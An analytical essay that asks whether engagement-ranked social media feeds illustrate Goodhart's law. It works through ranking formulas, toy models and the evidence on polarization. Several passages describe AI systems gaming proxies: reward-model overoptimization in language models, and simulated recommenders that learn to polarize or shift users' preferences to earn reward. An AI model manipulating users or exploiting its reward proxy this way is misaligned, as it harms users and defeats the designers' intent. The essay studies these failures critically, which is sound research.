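# Recommender systems as evidence for Goodhart's law in AI: what the disputed studies of feeds and polarization support

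## What a feed ranker optimizes, and why it became an example of Goodhart's law

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items from a large collection to show a particular person. Amazon and Netflix made such systems familiar around 2000 by using them to sell books and rent out films. Social media companies adopted them in the 2010s, and recommenders now determine much of what people see on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until July 2023), and in what order.

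Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing unintended harm, cite recommender systems as a case where such harm has already happened. In their account, companies set algorithms to maximize clicks and viewing time, and the public became angrier and more divided. They treat this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimizes it. Companies have documented fairly well what the algorithms maximize, but the effect on the public has been much harder to establish.

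### From a thousand posts to one feed

A feed ranker is the algorithm in a recommender system that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees. A platform can instead use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Researchers usually compare ranked feeds with chronological ones to find out what ranking does.

Platforms rank posts because they have too many to show each user. Facebook (2021) reported an average of more than 1,000 posts per user per day, for more than 2 billion people. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, listed four elements of the company's ranking system: the inventory of available stories, the signals that describe them, predictions of what the user will do with each one, and a relevancy score. Other platforms rank posts in much the same way.

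The system first gathers candidate posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that narrows the available posts to about 500. X gathers a few thousand candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from a search through everyone else's posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X published in August 2026.

A machine-learning model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate post. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the probability of a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a block or a report, and an estimate of how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarizes the method as one question: how did similar users engage with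 similar posts? The predictions come mainly from records of past behaviour, and engineers write very little psychology into the model. The predictions are often wrong. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks the predictions are powerful in aggregate, over many users and posts.

Last, the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. In symbols, with *a* running over the possible actions:

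score(user, post) = Σₐ weight(a) × P(a | user, post)

Suppose a ranker has to order two posts for a user called Ana. One is a friend's photo from a hike, and the other is a stranger's post mocking the party Ana votes for. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: weight × probability | Mocking post: probability | Mocking post: weight × probability |
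|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.30 |
| Report | −100 | 0.01% | −0.01 | 0.1% | −0.10 |
| Score | | | 0.19 | | 0.24 |

The mocking post ranks first because Ana is more likely to reply to it, even though she is more than twice as likely to like the photo and ten times as likely to report the mocking post. If engineers cut the reply weight from 10 to 5, the order reverses without any change in Ana, with the photo scoring 0.14 and the mocking post 0.09. The two posts tie at a weight of 7.5.

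Much of the designer's judgement therefore goes into choosing the weights. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that platforms adjust them frequently. When Twitter released part of its code in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to the interpretation in *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU’s Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply thus counted 54 times as much as a like. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A like now has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. A reply now counts only ten times as much as a like, except for original posts between people who follow each other, where a bonus raises the reply weight to 20.

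*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight on a report, −234, multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports from other people. A claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes, which mistakes the probability for a count. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the score at all.

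Engagement is most of the objective, but not all of it. X multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75 and reduces an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score, to keep one prolific account from filling the screen. The published code is also incomplete. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X held back the components that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

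### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement means any user activity that a platform can count, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The target is what the designer or the user cares about, such as value to the user or a healthy public debate. A proxy is a measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in place of the target.

Platforms use a proxy because they can't usefully measure their target when choosing which posts to show. A company may want people to be happy with the service and to come back next year, but it has no good way to trace next year's return to a particular post today. Engagement gives it feedback on every post. Narayanan writes for the Knight First Amendment Institute that "engagement is a proxy for high-level goals", and the developers know its limits.

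Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with sexualized thumbnails and other clickbait, so clicks became a steadily worse measure of whether people wanted the video, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. This is a small, clear case of Goodhart's law, and it doesn't depend on any claim about people's politics.

The larger example is less clear, partly because it involves more than one target. An angry reply keeps Ana on the site, where she sees advertisements, so engagement may be a good measure of the company's revenue. The problem is then that the company wants something different from what Ana or her country would want. One could fairly call that a conflict of interest. It counts as Goodhart's law only when the target is value to the user or to society.

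Economists distinguish Ana's revealed preference, which is what her behaviour is taken to show she wants, from her stated preference, which is what she says she wants to see when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that engagement-based ranking treats a reply as a sign that the user wants the post. If Ana replied in order to tell a stranger off, she might well say she would rather have seen the hike.

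In a toy model, a recommender can increase engagement by serving its users badly. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a network of agents who either cooperate with or cheat their neighbours. Agents look for a new neighbour only when the current one cheats, and Carvalho counted each switch as engagement with the recommender. Of the simple recommenders he compared, the one that always suggested cheats produced the most engagement, because its users were never satisfied. He also trained recommenders to maximize engagement, and these generally, though not always, left the simulated society worse off than ones trained to promote cooperation.

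### How the example spread

The charge that made recommenders notorious came from *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), a New York Times opinion piece by Zeynep Tufekci, then at the University of North Carolina. She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, YouTube began to play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denials. When she opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, YouTube soon recommended conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. She also found that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

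Her two most quoted lines differ in confidence: she hedged in writing that "YouTube may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", but not in writing that "YouTube leads viewers down a rabbit hole of extremism". She did raise a doubt herself: "Is this suspicion correct? Good data is hard to come by". She cited a Wall Street Journal investigation, conducted with the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot, which found that the site often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, reported her conclusion in Fortune the next day and called the exercise "unscientific". That seems right, since she gave no counts and had no comparison group. Her accounts and the newspaper's investigation recorded what YouTube recommended, not whether anyone's beliefs had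 changed. Her article assumes that beliefs do change: "our tastes adjust", she wrote, comparing the recommendations to an increasingly sugary menu.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, turned the charge into an argument about AI. His general position, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), is that nobody can write down and correctly weight everything people care about, so a machine that optimizes a fixed objective will end up pursuing something other than what people want. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) uses social media as a current example, and a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, reproduces most of the passage. For an algorithm built to maximize clicks, Russell writes, the "solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather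 than to show people what they like to click on. He says people with extreme political views "tend to be more predictable in which items they will click on", so the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to raise its own reward. Among the consequences he lists "the resurgence of fascism" and "potentially the end of the European Union and NATO". He ends the passage, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." A fuller transcription by Murray, in *Algorithms That Change Us*, includes Russell's concession that today's algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent".

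Russell's mechanism differs from Tufekci's. In her account, extreme content holds people's attention, while in his, extreme people are easier to predict, so the algorithm meets its objective better by making more people extreme. Evidence that YouTube recommended lurid videos would support her account but barely affect the case for his.

According to the forum post that quotes Russell, a sufficiently sophisticated system could change what people want to make them more predictable, but probably no present system does. Changing what a person wants is hard, and any gain in predictability would probably be lost in noise and be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like to click. The post also distinguishes between changing what people want and changing what they know about, which the passage treats as the same thing. A recommender can introduce someone to a new channel,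 whose later videos they then watch, without changing what they want.

The formula itself poses a further difficulty for Russell's mechanism, which needs an algorithm that learns from later rewards. The score for Ana's two posts contains only predictions about those posts now. It has no term for how likely Ana will be to click next month, so a ranker of this kind isn't rewarded for changing her. Someone who replied to the forum post pointed out that Facebook has experimented with an algorithm that does learn from later rewards, using deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards that can arrive over several steps) to adjust its notifications. The commenter added that seeing this had made them more concerned about what recommenders do to preferences. Platforms also test ranking algorithms on users and favour those that bring people back, which could conceivably select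 a ranker that changes its users even if the ranker does no planning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a later paper by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, addresses the problem directly.

By then, writers were citing the political harm in passing. Carvalho wrote in his introduction that poorly aligned metrics have "resulted in a host of hard-to-measure side-effects like political polarisation", and he gave Goodhart's law as the explanation.

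The example is still in use. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (18 August 2026), an article about a study of 715 X users, reports a "fundamental value misalignment" between the algorithmic feed and the values users profess, and attributes this to the use of engagement as a proxy for interest. This claim is more modest than Russell's because it does not say that the algorithm changes users' minds. But the article opens with a strong form of Goodhart's law: the better the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, "the further it drifts from what you actually care about". The study, as the article describes it, compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts they follow. That comparison can reveal a gap but cannot show that it widens as the algorithm improves, which would require comparing rankers of differing skill.

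### Four links

The full story, from a click-maximizing algorithm to a damaged democracy, is a chain of four claims:

1. The ranker raises engagement.
2. It does so by selecting content that departs from what users value.
3. Exposure to that content changes people's attitudes or behaviour.
4. Society changes as a result.

Tufekci's evidence and the study of 715 users both bear on link 2. Russell asserts all four links. Any link can hold while the next one fails. For example, Ana may get the mocking post, dislike it, type an irritated reply and still vote as she would have anyway. The proxy would still have diverged from her stated preference, which supports a modest claim about Goodhart's law but comes nowhere near supporting a claim about the fall of NATO.

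Link 4 is also more than the sum of link 3 over many people. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research finding that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Less civil politics also affects people who have never used the app. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand volunteers will mostly miss such system-wide effects, which appear only when everyone's feed changes.

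Studies of polarization mostly test link 3. Researchers change the feeds of some users, leave others alone, and survey both groups afterwards. Nature Asia (2026) summarizes an experiment of this type on nearly 5,000 X users, which reported a shift toward more conservative opinions among people who had the algorithm switched on.

Polarization comes in two kinds, and either can grow without the other. Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Surveys usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policy. It grows, for example, when one party's voters come to favour much lower immigration while the other's come to favour more.

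Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of an outcome across people or posts, so they can compare outcomes measured on different scales. For instance, Milli and colleagues found that tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed 0.24 SD more animosity toward the reader's political opponents than tweets in a chronological feed. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

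A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in such an estimate as a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose people who spend a month on a chronological feed end up with a partisan gap 1 degree smaller than everyone else's, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 degrees smaller to 1 degree larger. This is a null result because the interval includes zero, meaning the data are consistent with no effect. The result is still evidence against a 10-degree reduction, but a 2-degree reduction remains quite possible. An interval from 15 degrees smaller to 13 degrees larger would also be a null result, but we would learn little from it because it would include large effects in both directions.

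## Theory: how much harm weak optimization of a proxy should cause

If a month without a ranked feed narrows the partisan gap by 1 degree, that could be evidence against the Goodhart explanation, or it could be about the effect that explanation implies. Goodhart's law alone can't settle which, because it doesn't specify how much harm to expect. Simple models can provide an estimate, and in the simplest one, choosing among a few hundred posts causes little harm.

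### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes someone who has a goal but can observe only a metric, and who keeps whatever scores above a threshold on that metric. For a feed, the goal is a post's value to Ana and the metric is the engagement the ranker predicts. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that make the metric diverge from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

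Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. Suppose a ranker scores photos by how many seconds Ana spends looking at them. She looks at her cousin's blurry wedding picture for twenty seconds, partly out of interest and partly because it is hard to make out. The longest-viewed photo out of hundreds tends to be high in both interest and noise, so it is usually good, but not as good as its score implies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out the same problem in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

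Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric escapes this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to correct, since anyone can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score. Both claims seem right. If every photo's score has the same amount of noise, the discount shrinks all the scores in proportion. The engineers can then estimate more accurately how much Ana will like the top photo, but the ranking doesn't change, so she still sees the same one.

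Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among people who watch between ten minutes and an hour of cooking videos a day, the longer viewers may well enjoy them more. Someone who watches for six hours is outside that range and may be watching because they can't sleep. This failure can happen because the designer fitted too simple a relationship to ordinary cases, or because the relationship itself changes past a certain point. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

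In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. A platform that starts the next video automatically will raise its watch time, partly by playing videos that nobody is watching.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. Some YouTube uploaders did this when clicks determined the ranking, by putting sexualized thumbnails on their videos. Manheim and Garrabrant also put the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. When people respond to a feed's ranking in this way, they change which posts exist, which affects every user, including those whose feeds are chronological.

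### A model with quality and provocation

Suppose each post has a quality *q* and a provocation *r*. Both vary from post to post along a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1 (a standard normal distribution), and neither depends on the other. Provocation attracts engagement and costs the reader something:

engagement = q + b·r

value = q − c·r

Here *b* is how strongly provocation attracts clicks and replies, and *c* is how much it harms the reader, both relative to the effect of quality. The ranker measures only engagement and shows the most engaging of *n* posts.

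Engagement follows a bell curve too, with an SD of √(1 + b²), because the variances of its two parts add. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve lies, on average, some number *m* of SDs above the mean, and *m* depends only on *n*. The winning post's expected engagement is therefore m·√(1 + b²). Quality contributes a share 1/(1 + b²) of the variance in engagement, so it also accounts for that share of the winner's lead. This gives an expected quality of m/√(1 + b²), and the same reasoning gives an expected provocation of b·m/√(1 + b²). Substituting both into the formula for value:

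expected value = (1 − bc) · m / √(1 + b²)

A post picked at random has an expected value of 0, so the formula gives the reader's gain or loss from ranking. The table shows this for b = 1, where provocation attracts people as strongly as quality does.

| Posts to choose from | m | Provocation of the chosen post | Value if c = 0.9 | Value if c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
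| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.23 | −0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.34 | −0.69 |

With 1,000 posts to choose from, the ranker picks one that is more provocative than about 99% of them. The reader's value changes by only 0.23 in one direction or 0.46 in the other, because quality also rises by 2.29 and the two nearly cancel. A researcher who coded the tone of this feed would report a large effect, while one who measured what readers got out of it might find none.

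The effect also grows slowly with the size of the pool. Going from 10 posts to 1,000 about doubles it, and doubling it again would take more than ten billion. For large *n*, *m* grows like √(2 ln n), a standard result that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses to analyse how language models pick among answers.

Whether optimization helps or hurts the reader depends on whether *bc* is above or below 1, not on the number of posts. At c = 0.9, more optimization always helps a little, and at c = 1.2 it hurts from the first step. In the second case, engagement had a slightly negative correlation with value, about −0.09, even before anybody optimized it. It was therefore a bad proxy from the start, which is a different failure from a good proxy that stops working when it is optimized.

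*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves a similar result for bell curves in general. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and metric, the expected goal keeps rising as the metric rises, even though the correlation between goal and metric fades to zero among the very top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law.

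Setting *b* = 1 probably favors the critics of feeds. The 0.24 SD increase in animosity that Milli and colleagues found on Twitter gives a rough check. If the ranker showed the top tenth of its candidates, which lie about 1.75 SD above average, and animosity were the only kind of provocation, then *b* would be about 0.14, and readers would be worse off only if *c* exceeded 7. The exact figure is unreliable because real posts differ in more than two ways, but it suggests that a fairly weak pull toward provocation can make a feed measurably nastier.

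### When a gain turns into a loss

For optimization to help at first and harm later, the model needs a curve or a heavy tail.

Take the curve first. Keep engagement at q + r, but let value be q − 0.4·r², so that a little spice costs almost nothing and a lot costs a great deal (as does extreme blandness). The winner's quality still grows in proportion to *m*, while the penalty grows roughly with *m* squared:

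gain over a random post = m/√2 − 0.2·(m² + s² − 1)

where s² is the variance of the highest of *n* draws. The gain is 0.75 with 10 posts, 0.68 with 100 and 0.37 with 1,000. With a million posts it is −1.1. The ranker follows the same rule throughout and each larger pool raises engagement further, but somewhere between 100 and a million posts a feed that was good for readers becomes bad for them.

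A heavy-tailed distribution produces enormous values far more often than a bell curve does. If provocation had such a tail and quality did not, the winner of a huge pool would win on provocation alone, and value would fall even where *bc* is well below 1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out a version of this in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error in the metric follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection on the metric becomes stricter, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply back to what a random choice would have given, because only an extreme error could produce such a high score, which therefore carries no information about the goal.

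They suggest that in their setting, when the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak effect. The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on how the errors are distributed, which nobody has measured for feeds.

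The best-known measurement of the rise and fall comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people should like them. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models learned from most of those labels to imitate it. A language model then wrote *n* answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a small model scored highest. They fitted the resulting gold reward with

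R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. When one picks the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* is 1.18 for n = 10 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

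Over this range *m* is close to 1.3 times *d*, so a ranker in the linear two-ingredient model follows nearly the same curve as the formula with β set to zero. The gold reward declines only because of the β term. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise could never produce the decline, and they attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart. As selection gets stronger, the small model has to score answers unlike any it learned from. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond what anyone wants.

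The peak is easy to miss, as an example with invented numbers shows. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers. It is 0.83 at n = 10 and 0.95 at n = 1,000, and it doesn't return to zero until n reaches about 24 million. Somebody who compared 10 answers with 1,000 would conclude that harder optimization helps, even though the reward starts falling after about 150.

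Gao and colleagues compare this decline to the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), where the proxy leaves out features that people care about. The omitted features compete with the included ones for limited resources, so optimizing the proxy far enough removes them. Suppose a reader's value is √x + √y, where *x* is the effort spent making posts entertaining and *y* is the effort spent making them accurate. Total effort can't exceed 100, and the proxy counts only *x*. With 20 units of each, value is 8.9. Raising *x* to 80 uses the idle effort and increases value to 13.4. After that, *x* can grow only if *y* shrinks, and at x = 100 value has fallen to 10. Under harsher conditions than those in this example, the loss is unlimited.

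Later work has extended and qualified Gao's curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Khalaf and colleagues proved that when one picks the best of *n*, the true reward changes direction at most once as *n* increases. It can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the rise and fall is "inevitable", as their abstract claims and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats.

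*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but the best answer still scores highest. The harm from optimizing a proxy therefore depends on whether its errors favour particular kinds of answer.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their main test, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than a plain logarithm (99.0%) but far more than a straight line (57.1%). The comparisons came from the gold reward itself, so the result doesn't imply that platforms are safe because they have billions of clicks. Clicks are data about the proxy,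 and more of them will improve predictions of engagement without bringing engagement closer to value.

### Whether feed rankers are weak optimizers

The idea that weak optimizers do little damage has some formal support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most published cases of AI systems exploiting a faulty objective are benign. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe when it pursues almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. In their example, an untrained robot falls over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. The theorem does not establish where a feed ranker falls between these extremes.

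On a single visit, a feed ranker's optimization seems to be near the weak end. Facebook's early model passes about 500 posts to the next stage and X gathers a few thousand, so *m* is between 3.0 and 3.7 even if the user looks only at the first post. The ranker's predictions of engagement are also poor. If predicted engagement has a correlation of 0.5 with actual engagement, the theoretical model's effects on provocation and value are both halved, as if the pool had shrunk from 1,000 posts to 12. Some experimental evidence also suggests that rankers get less engagement than they could. The ranker's horizon is short too, because its score covers only Ana's reaction to the post in front of her.

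Rankers also have guardrails, which are rules and penalties that keep them from simply choosing the most engaging posts. Examples include X's large negative weight on predicted reports and the components that filter out posts that break the rules. In the linear model, a guardrail amounts to a smaller *b*, which means provocation has less effect on the ranking. With 1,000 posts and c = 1.2, the reader loses 0.46 when *b* is 1 but gains 1.16 if a penalty on provocation cuts *b* to 0.5.

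The opposing argument is that the ranker is only the innermost part of the optimization. Companies have run A/B tests on their rankers for years, showing different versions to different users and keeping whichever does better. Gains from successive tests can add up, which a single choice from a pool doesn't allow. Suppose engineers try two new variants, keep the better one, and start again from there. If each variant's effect on engagement is a random draw with an SD of *s*, and the effects simply add, then 100 rounds gain about 56*s*. Drawing all 200 variants at once and keeping the best would gain about 2.7*s*. Real improvements surely shrink as the easy ones run out, so 56*s* is more an upper limit than an estimate, but the slow growth in the table above doesn't limit the gains from repeated testing.

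Gao and colleagues found a related difference between methods. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the KL divergence grew only with the logarithm of *n*. With reinforcement learning, where each step starts from where the last one ended, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed more of it to achieve the same gain.

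The harm also depends on how creators respond. If they learn that provocative posts do better and raise the average level of provocation by 1 SD, the value of every post drops by *c*, however the feed ranks them. At *c* = 0.9, that loss is about four times the 0.23 that readers gain from ranking 1,000 posts. An experiment on some users' feeds would miss this loss because it affects the whole system.

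So the software that sorts Ana's 500 posts this morning can fairly be called a weak optimizer. It is much less clear that the company and its creators are weak optimizers over ten years, and experiments that switch the ranker off for a few weeks mostly measure the software's effect.

### Simulations in which recommenders change their users

In both versions of the model, the reader's tastes are fixed. Russell worried that a recommender would change them, and several groups have built simulated users to test whether this happens.

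In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners trained only on immediate reward. An outer procedure trained many copies and replaced those that did badly with copies of those that did well. This selection could favour learners that changed their surroundings to make later rewards easier to get, even though none of them had any reason to plan ahead. In the paper's recommender simulation, it led to larger shifts in who used the system and what those users were interested in. A/B testing selects among rankers in much the same way, which makes a ranker's short horizon less reassuring.

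*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) comes closest to Russell's story. It used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice, to recommend political posts to simulated users. The algorithm consistently learned to polarize the users with its early recommendations, then got more reliable clicks by catering to their polarized tastes.

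Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tried to predict such shifts before a recommender is deployed. They trained a model of users on past interactions, used it to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences, and penalized recommenders that moved preferences outside a range they considered safe. One way to define that range is by how preferences would drift without interference from the system. In simulation, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement.

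All three results depend on how the researchers programmed their simulated users to behave. Evans and Kasirzadeh's algorithm could polarize users because the simulation let posts polarize them, and it did better when it polarized them because polarized users clicked more predictably. That is good evidence that a long-horizon learner will find such an effect if one exists. A simulation can't show whether posts have this effect on real people, or how large it is. Carroll and colleagues come closest to addressing this, since their method learns from records of behaviour, but the records in their experiments also came from simulated users, so the test showed that the method could recover dynamics the researchers had built in.

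In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's toy recommender, the outcome can depend heavily on one line of code. The system recommends a number, and a user who prefers 0.2 asks for something higher or lower. The user's taste drifts toward whatever the system has already shown. The hypothetical designers underestimate this drift by a factor of ten and use that estimate to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm. Across those versions, their measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, scores only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available version scores 56,539 on true satisfaction.

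The heavy tail in this example comes largely from the scoring rule. The formula for satisfaction divides by the squared distance between the recommendation and the user's current taste, plus a tiny constant. A recommendation that misses by 0.1 therefore scores about 100 points and an exact hit scores 100,000, so near-perfect hits dominate the totals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

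The same caution applies to Carvalho's simulated network, in which recommending cheats produced the most engagement. His agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, although both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. Agents tend to copy neighbours who score higher. Once everyone cooperates, nobody looks for a new neighbour and engagement falls to zero. Engagement and welfare conflict in the simulation because he defined engagement as a sign of dissatisfaction. On a real platform, satisfied users may well come back more often, which would reduce or remove the conflict.

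### How the explanation could fail

A sceptic can fairly object that Goodhart's law doesn't predict how much harm feeds should cause, because people use it to explain either outcome. They would have cited it if feeds had badly damaged democracy, and they still cite it when experiments find little effect, adding that the optimizer was weak.

The complaint is more serious because the term is loosely defined. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that any natural definition including the regressional kind is very broad, and that the regressional kind doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Almost every measure has some noise, so under such a definition almost every use of a measure is an example. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises a related doubt about the formal work, saying that earlier papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's,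 didn't directly address which models could be informative about its most extreme form.

Weak optimization is one of several possible explanations for the small measured harm, and these explanations predict different things. Engagement may track value fairly well, so that there was never much harm to find, although surveys showing gaps between engagement and stated preferences are evidence against this. Researchers may have looked for polarization when the harm was to sleep or to the accuracy of people's beliefs. Guardrails may have removed the worst posts. The studies may also have been too small or too short to detect real harm.

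These explanations come apart when somebody changes the optimization strength and holds everything else fixed.

| Explanation of small measured harm | Effect of a stronger ranker | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimization | Harm grows with each increase | Rankers with fewer candidates or worse predictions do less harm |
| Engagement tracks value | Readers report more value | People say they want what they engage with |
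| Wrong harm measured | Polarization stays flat while another harm grows | Studies of other outcomes find effects at today's strength |
| Guardrails | Little change while the guardrails stay on | Harm appears when engineers remove the guardrails and change nothing else |
| Insensitive studies | Unclear, because noise hides it | Larger or longer studies find harm at today's strength |

If readers reported more value at every step up in optimization strength, that would be evidence against the weak-optimization explanation. Its defenders could answer that value starts to fall only under still stronger optimization, which Gao's formula shows is possible. But the sceptic's complaint would still hold unless they also said roughly where the fall begins.

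Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is a poor version of this test. It gives only two levels of optimization strength, and it also changes other things, such as how old the posts are and which accounts they come from. A better experiment would randomly assign users to rankers that differ only in how many candidate posts they consider or how accurately they predict, with the same guardrails and the same pool of posts. Even that would miss how creators respond, because measuring their response would require changing the ranker for whole communities at once.

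The experiment would also have to be large. If ranking ten candidates raises affective polarization by 0.02 SD, then under the linear model, ranking 1,000 would raise it by about 0.04 SD. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A platform could easily find that many people, but few outside researchers could.

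## Observation: YouTube audits and viewing records

Researchers outside YouTube can record what it recommends and what people watch, but they can't switch its ranker off or change its strength. Since 2019 they have gathered this data in three ways. Some have simulated viewers, or real people who click by a fixed rule, follow a series of recommendations. Others collect records from people who watch whatever they like. The most recent design combines the two by having a bot copy a real person's viewing history and then follow YouTube's recommendations.

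These studies test Tufekci's claim that YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos. They measure exposure, so they can't show whether a video changed anybody's opinions. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers slant the recommendations and survey viewers afterwards. The studies also don't measure value to the user, since an extreme video can be exactly what the viewer wanted.

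### Viewers who follow the recommendations

An audit records what an algorithm recommends to real or simulated users. An early one, Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and traced how recommendations directed viewers between them. It found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, according to the summary in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). McCann replied in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the result applies only to people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history. This is a serious limitation because a rabbit hole may form when YouTube learns what someone likes and offers a stronger version, and it can't learn that from a viewer without a history.

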